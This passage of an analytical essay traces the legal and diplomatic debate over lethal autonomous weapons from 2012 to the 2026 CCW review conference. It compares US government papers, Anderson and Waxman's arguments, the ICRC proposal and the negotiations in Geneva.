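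The humanitarian argument had been central to the case against a ban since 2012, and in 2018 the United States devoted a paper to it. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* gives examples from weapons already in service or under development. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. Some munitions destroy themselves if they miss. Defensive guns that shoot down mortar rounds give a commander time to think before firing back into a populated area. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it, whereas Goose had counted stigma among the benefits of banning landmines.

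These examples show that precision saves lives. They are weaker evidence for letting a machine choose its targets, because in most of them either a person chose the target and the machine helped to hit it, or the target was a rocket. The United States said in its 2017 paper that states are not necessarily obliged to use "smart" weapons whenever they have them. Yet in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), it suggested that using an autonomous system more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage might be a precaution a commander should take. This is close to Schmitt's argument about precautions.

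By 2018 many delegations wanted the GGE to concentrate on human control. The United States replied that control was a means of complying with the law, not an end in itself, and that less manual control can serve human intentions better. Its example was a system on Air Force jets that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent, then returns control to the pilot. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had criticised "meaningful human control" on similar grounds in 2014. Their criticism preceded the US reply, but the directive had already used the word "judgment" in 2012, before the campaign for meaningful human control began.

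In the same paper, the United States called it impractical to codify best practices or set new international standards, because changing technology might soon make them obsolete. In 2018 it wanted states instead to exchange information about their practice and run their own thorough reviews, guided by the principles of the law of war. Anderson and Waxman had used the argument about obsolescence against an early treaty, but not against common standards, which were the whole purpose of the diplomacy they proposed.

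The American position later shifted. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists among American submissions a set of principles and good practices from 2022, and draft articles from 2023 that contain prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL. The draft articles resemble the instrument that Anderson and his co-authors had expected in 2014, which would mostly restate existing law. But they also have a simpler explanation than Anderson's influence, since a government facing widespread demands for new rules had reason to offer its own text.

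### Who has to obey the law?

Anderson and Waxman held that whatever selects and fires at a target, person or machine, must be able to meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. This seems to contradict the position of the United States, which held that a weapon need not make legal determinations at all. The Defense Department had already written in its 2015 Law of War Manual that these rules bind people, not weapons. In 2017 the United States pointed out that homing missiles had been in use for many years without anyone requiring them to decide whether their targets were lawful.

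The 2019 US paper explains how the law applies in three situations. In the first, an operator fires at an enemy missile launcher with a missile that recognises the launcher's radar signals and steers towards them. The law applies almost exactly as it would to an unguided missile. In the second, a computer suggests that an object is a military target. Whether the operator may rely on the suggestion depends on how often the computer mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other intelligence shows, and how urgent the decision is. The third is the hardest, because the commander activates a system without knowing what it will attack. The paper's example is an active protection system, which shoots down rockets aimed at a vehicle or a position.

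Suppose a commander switches one on in a town. Beforehand, she considers how reliably it recognises rockets, where the debris might land and how many people are nearby, and concludes that the expected harm is not excessive. The machine then needs only to recognise rockets. If a crowd gathers an hour later, the machine has no duty to notice. The commander should be monitoring it, if that is feasible, and should switch it off if the risk has become excessive. (The town and the crowd are invented.)

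Under Anderson and Waxman's principle, a system operating alone would itself have to take account of any crowd of civilians. Their "hard rules" for early weapons would do so crudely, by making the system hold fire. For a supervised system, this principle and the American rule have much the same effect. They differ when the radio link is down or events move too fast for anyone to intervene, the conditions that Anderson and Waxman expected to drive armies towards autonomy. The American rule is easier to satisfy in those conditions because it depends on what the commander knew when she activated the system, so how well it protects civilians depends on the accuracy of her forecast.

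This also affects accountability. The United States insisted that states are responsible for what their forces do with autonomous weapons, and that individuals are responsible for their own decisions. But it added that accidents and malfunctions do not in themselves violate the law of war, even when they kill civilians. Critics had worried that a machine could kill the wrong people without anyone having behaved badly. Under the American position, such a killing may not be a violation at all. This is a defensible reading of current law, but it is also an argument for changing that law.

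The United States also disagreed with Anderson and Waxman about weapons reviews. They wanted it to assert that every country must conduct them, and thought it very likely that Washington accepted the duty as customary law. In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the government wrote that it does not regard Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires the reviews, as reflecting customary law, and that it reviews its own weapons as good practice. On that view, it cannot argue that another country outside the protocol breaks the law by skipping a review.

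### Looking for a direct link

A citation would be the most likely sign that officials had worked from Anderson and Waxman's papers, but there is none in the 2017 paper on autonomy and IHL, the two 2018 papers, the 2019 paper or the 2020 commentary. The 2017 paper has no footnotes, and the footnotes of the other four never name Anderson, Waxman, Reisner or Schmitt. (This count excludes the Manual.) Governments seldom cite professors in such papers, so the absence is only mild evidence against influence. Still, the drafters were willing to cite outside sources. The paper on humanitarian benefits cites news articles, manufacturers' brochures and, for a remotely operated gun mount, Wikipedia. For law and policy, the papers mainly cite treaties, the Manual and the directive.

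The differences between Anderson's legal views and the US government's are better evidence about his influence than the similarities. Several lawyers concluded that autonomy is not illegal in itself, so the presence of that view in an American paper is weak evidence of where it came from. Anderson and Waxman's indifference to whether "a 'who' or a 'what'" attacks is more distinctive, and the government rejected it, stating in 2020 that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for using them.

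Personal contact with officials is possible. Waxman had worked in the Pentagon, but he left government in 2007, five years before the directive. In their 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman thank named readers and "several others who prefer to remain unnamed", and say that they first presented the essay to a Hoover Institution task force. Some of the unnamed readers may have been officials, but nothing in the note confirms this. A firmer connection is the Temple University journal's symposium issue, which carried Anderson's article on cyber-weapons, Hollis's article, and one on weapons reviews by Michael Meier, a government lawyer who had represented the United States at the Geneva meetings. By then the directive was about four years old and the Manual was already in print.

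The Congressional Research Service primer describes the directive and records that the government does not currently support a ban. Reports for Congress can spread an argument among legislators, but this one came too late to have influenced the original policy.

The evidence suggests parallel work more than borrowing. Anderson and Waxman publicly defended an approach that Pentagon lawyers were already following, and the clearest documented borrowing is still Anderson and Waxman's use of the directive's definition. They may have made officials more confident in the approach, or supplied arguments in conversation, but the papers do not show it.

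### Eleven principles

The United States was in a minority in Geneva. After the exchange of views at the GGE's first meeting, Acheson (2017) reported for a disarmament group, in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, that most states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in its *Report on Activities* (2018), called for at least four weeks of talks the following year and asked every participating state to explain its position on a ban. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a few governments could block negotiations.

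By 2018 the main opponents of a new treaty were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia and South Korea. *Autonomous Weapons*, a law review article that defends reliance on existing law, summarises the reasons such states gave. They argued that existing IHL was sufficient and that greater autonomy in weapons might spare civilians. They also argued that regulating a fast-moving technology would be very difficult and perhaps counterproductive, particularly when civilian companies were developing much of it. Britain said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons and that current law was enough. Israel emphasised the possible humanitarian advantages, and Australia the value of weapons reviews. Russia argued that it was too early to regulate weapons that did not yet exist in working form, and that the talks must not restrict civilian technology.

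Russia is also on the list, so agreement with Anderson and Waxman is not by itself evidence of their influence. They had named Russia as a country that might build and sell an unlawful autonomous weapon, and had rejected the argument that it was too early to discuss rules. Sharing their legal premise also did not commit Russia to their plan for publishing standards and comparing reviews.

The GGE nevertheless agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and CCW members endorsed the full set that November. Under the first, IHL "continues to apply fully" to all weapons systems. Under others, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, accountability runs through a human chain of command, and states determine whether new weapons are lawful, in accordance with their obligations. States should assess risks and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and the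 spread of the weapons. They should consider how the technology might help armies comply with the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, and not hinder peaceful uses. Under the principle added in 2019, human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. The final principle on the list is that the CCW is an appropriate place for this work.

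Both camps could accept the principles because the text did not settle whether existing law was enough. A government that opposed a treaty could treat the first principle as sufficient, while a supporter could treat it as a minimum for new law to build on. The term "human-machine interaction" let delegates discuss human control without requiring it. The principle on weapons reviews refers to "States' obligations", so the United States could endorse it and still deny that it was bound by Article 36. References to "potential policy measures" did not specify the measures. Agreement on the principles kept the talks going, as supporters of a treaty wanted, in a forum where opponents had a veto.

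The principles partly meet the minimum that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman wanted in 2014 from an international instrument. They confirm that IHL governs autonomous weapons and that states already obliged to review weapons must review these. They omit any statement that the weapons are not inherently illegal, which a supporter of a ban could not have accepted.

### The political declaration of 2023

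In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. It revised the text that autumn after consulting other governments, and more than forty had endorsed it by the end of November. The declaration is not legally binding and covers military AI in general, from weapons to software that supports decisions. Governments that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people involved, test systems throughout their service and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Many of these commitments extend the directive's requirements to other countries.

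The 2023 declaration comes closer to Anderson and Waxman's proposal than any other American initiative of these years. In 2013 they had urged the United States to offer its internal standards as a basis for discussion and build "a gradually coalescing set of shared practices and expectations" with other states. The declaration likewise moves from national policy to common norms without a treaty. But it came a decade later. Anderson and Waxman had warned that Washington must act before international expectations hardened, and by 2023 many governments had already decided they wanted binding law.

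The declaration is also weak on transparency, which Anderson and Waxman thought was the most demanding part of developing shared norms. They wrote that such norms develop only if governments share some information about their principles, policies and practices, and that the United States would have to resist its habit of secrecy. Endorsing states agree to keep discussing these matters, but nobody checks what they do, and they do not have to publish test results or legal reviews. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

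## From a choice between two camps to the 2026 review conference

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organization that promotes IHL, called for binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. This two-tier approach became the leading proposal, though it matched neither of the positions Anderson and Waxman had described, regulation under existing law and a ban. Its supporters accept that armies can use many autonomous weapons lawfully, as Anderson and Waxman had argued since 2012, but they still want the treaty that the pair opposed. Governments began to argue instead about which systems to prohibit and whether the rules had to be binding.

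### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC explained its legal reasoning in a 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. In a summary added to the March 2026 edition, the ICRC proposed prohibiting systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and systems designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area of operation and scale of use. Armed forces could use these weapons only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

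Much of this resembles the caution that Anderson and Waxman expected of responsible armies. In their article with Reisner, they had also suggested a human override and a self-disabling mechanism.

But the ICRC's rules are stricter. The imaginary targeting system fires at enemy machines unless it detects someone within 200 metres. Anderson and Waxman's rule would let it shoot in a city whenever the street was empty, while the ICRC's rules would keep it out of cities. There are few civilians at sea, but an underwater vehicle that has lost contact with its operators cannot easily meet the ICRC's demand for supervision. The ICRC accepts self-destruction or self-neutralization where necessary, which might help, but jammed and broken communication links were among the reasons Anderson and Waxman gave for expecting autonomy.

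The ICRC derives most of its limits from existing law. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Yet IHL requires people to judge whether their attacks are lawful. So the commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That is possible only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

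The ICRC and the United States share this argument's premises that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that it binds people, not machines. The ICRC adds that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons altogether, and Anderson and Waxman would have agreed about any weapon that nobody could aim. They would probably have disagreed with the ICRC about machine learning. The ICRC thinks a system that keeps changing after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its users cannot control its effects, whereas Anderson, Reisner and Waxman thought opaque software changed little.

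The ICRC argues that even limits the law already contains need a new treaty, because military practice is changing. It describes practice so far as fairly cautious. Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them. But armies are now investing in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and are widening the range of targets. The ICRC fears that without written limits, future practice will weaken existing protections, whereas Anderson and Waxman had expected practice to build the norms.

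Parts of the proposal also go beyond current law. Proportionality permits some expected harm to civilians, so a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would be new. The ICRC says that complying with the law is especially difficult in attacks on people, because a person's status can change rapidly, as when a soldier surrenders. That difficulty is a good reason for caution, but it does not make every such attack illegal. So states would have to agree to a general prohibition on targeting people, and opponents cannot dismiss it as a repetition of existing law.

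### The case for existing law in 2026

The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful would rule out some weapons that other writers defend. Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics in Hamburg, defends one such weapon in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The headquarters is important enough that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone in the headquarters, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five of the civilians because it mistakes brooms for rifles and telephones for pistols.

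Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and, unless some other military need prevents it, must use it, because the rule on precautions requires the less harmful means. This is Schmitt's argument about precautions with numbers added. It is harder to justify the way the drone kills civilians, because it picks them out and shoots them, while the bomb kills those who happen to be near the target. Wood replies that the attack is the human decision to strike the headquarters, that the drone only executes a process, and that a bomb cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all.

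On the ICRC's reasoning, a commander who expects the drone to shoot cleaners cannot say that every possible strike will be lawful. The disagreement depends largely on whether the "attack" is the whole mission or each separate shot. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not obviously settle the question, though a new treaty could. Wood's example is strongest as a reply to the claim that a weapon which sometimes misidentifies people is always illegal. It is a weaker guide to what armies will do, because he assumes that the attacker knows the drone's error rate and that the only alternative is worse.

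Wood does not cite Anderson or Waxman in any of his 78 notes. He credits Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch with an early version of his own argument, and says that critics then took more care for a time to separate weapons from their uses, but later confused the two again. His view of the status of machines is also closer to the US government's than to that of Anderson and Waxman, who thought it morally incidental whether a person or a machine selected the target. The difference matters a great deal to Wood because he argues that the drone's legality depends on its not being an agent. His article shows that a scholar can now defend reliance on existing law at length without citing Anderson and Waxman, though one article cannot show how the whole field treats them.

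### The rolling text

While scholars argued over what the law required, governments in the CCW told the GGE in November 2023 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They did so "without prejudging its nature" (UN document, 2025), which allowed delegates to work on the contents without deciding whether the result would be a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put the elements into a draft known as the rolling text. One of its main phrases was "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with the campaigners' preferred word, "control". Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At the same session,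 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the text.

The number of states ready to negotiate passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined, according to the women's peace organization WILPF. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's 128. Both figures come from groups that want a treaty, and a government ready to negotiate has not promised to sign the outcome.

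Russia and the United States were not among the supporters. Reuters reported in March (via ThePrint) that they and others opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient. In den Bosch told Reuters that others saw gaps in accountability, because IHL places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. The United States had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same premise in its earlier papers.

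The GGE's last session ended on 4 September. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that it was uncertain whether the delegates would agree on anything. They adopted a report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to a preparatory meeting for the review conference. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes a post in which the Dutch foreign minister called this an important step in regulating the weapons. Another UN transcript records that Turkey was ready to accept the report only on the understanding that it set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and was no basis for a binding instrument. As with the guiding principles of 2019, governments had agreed on a text but disagreed about whether it added anything to the law.

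### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The GGE's mandate was ending, so the CCW's review conference in November had to decide what came next. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower timetable of 30 days over 2027 and 2028. Løvold also reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, which he took as evidence of broad support for international controls. Support for a treaty was narrower, at 98 states by the campaign's count midway through the conference, published in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

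The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but any state could stop it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts in the final days. By Thursday evening, the main provisions were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have given states the same task the GGE had just finished. A heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

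On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight the supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol, and then the presumption that there would be a treaty. At about two in the morning the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

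States therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be binding. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press described the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wanted a treaty, and he relies on corridor talk for his report that the Russian delegation lacked instructions to accept any negotiations. But his account of the outcome agrees with the Associated Press's.

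The proposal to codify existing law was close to the instrument that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had expected in 2014. But delegates reached it through bargaining, to keep Russia and the United States in the process, and nothing in Løvold's account indicates that anyone took it from a law journal. The proposal also failed to produce a clear commitment. The United States had offered its own draft articles in 2023, but Løvold describes it as working alongside Russia to weaken the text in 2026.

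### The predictions of 2013

Anderson and Waxman predicted that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would resist a treaty, and Russia and the United States have done so. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the pair were also advising one of those governments to oppose a ban. They expected the leading powers to stay outside a treaty that others joined, but in the CCW those powers have kept the others from starting one. Løvold now expects supporters to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. If they succeed, it will be possible to test Anderson and Waxman's more important claim, that a treaty without the main producers would achieve little.

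Their prediction that states could not agree on a definition has proved less accurate. In the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), delegates had provisionally agreed to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Part of the sentence was still in brackets, and nothing was final until the whole text was agreed. Still, Wood points out that the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which disagree about what to do about these weapons, all use variations of the same definition.

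Anderson and Waxman's underlying worry about where to draw a line still applies. The common definition is so broad that it includes guns that have defended ships for decades, and the ICRC even counts mines as simple autonomous weapons. A treaty would therefore have to draw its line somewhere else. The two-tier approach draws one at unpredictability, which, like autonomy, is a matter of degree. Wood argues that the useful question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. It is easier to say whether a weapon targets people, although a tank with a crew inside is a hard case. The mines are also awkward for Anderson because, on the ICRC's definition, most states have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon, and he helped to draft an early text for that ban.

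The forecast that genuine autonomy would stay rare and mostly involve machines fighting machines has held up better. The practice that the ICRC describes is close to what Anderson and Waxman expected. According to the ABC News article, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely. Autonomy looks less rare if the definition includes mines and anti-missile guns, which are common. The trends that worry the ICRC are all moving away from the limited uses that Anderson and Waxman had in mind.

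There is less evidence that shared norms have emerged through practice. Many armies supervise their autonomous weapons and keep them away from civilians, and the ICRC treats these practices as limits that armies have already set for themselves. But these weapons are mostly defensive, and some were in service long before 2013. The 2023 political declaration was closer to the deliberate exchange of standards that Anderson and Waxman wanted, but Russia and China did not join it. The common language that includes Russia came from the Geneva talks, where diplomats negotiated a text that might become a treaty.

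Even where the predictions about what governments would do were right, they do not show that existing law is adequate. CNA (2026) attributed the weak agreement in November to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and the Associated Press wrote that both want more freedom to develop these weapons. Where one government can block a decision, deadlock shows only that at least one government objected. If Russia believed that a treaty would merely repeat existing law, it would seem to have little to lose by negotiating one.

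A defender of the existing-law position can reply that writing rules down settles disputed interpretations, and that a government that reads the law more loosely than the ICRC does could lose a good deal if the ICRC's reading prevailed. That is a reasonable motive for refusing, but anyone who gives it concedes that existing law leaves important questions open. The size of the majority does not prove the law inadequate, because governments may want a treaty for moral or strategic reasons. The rate at which autonomous weapons hit the wrong targets after passing a legal review would be better evidence, but armed forces have little reason to publish it.
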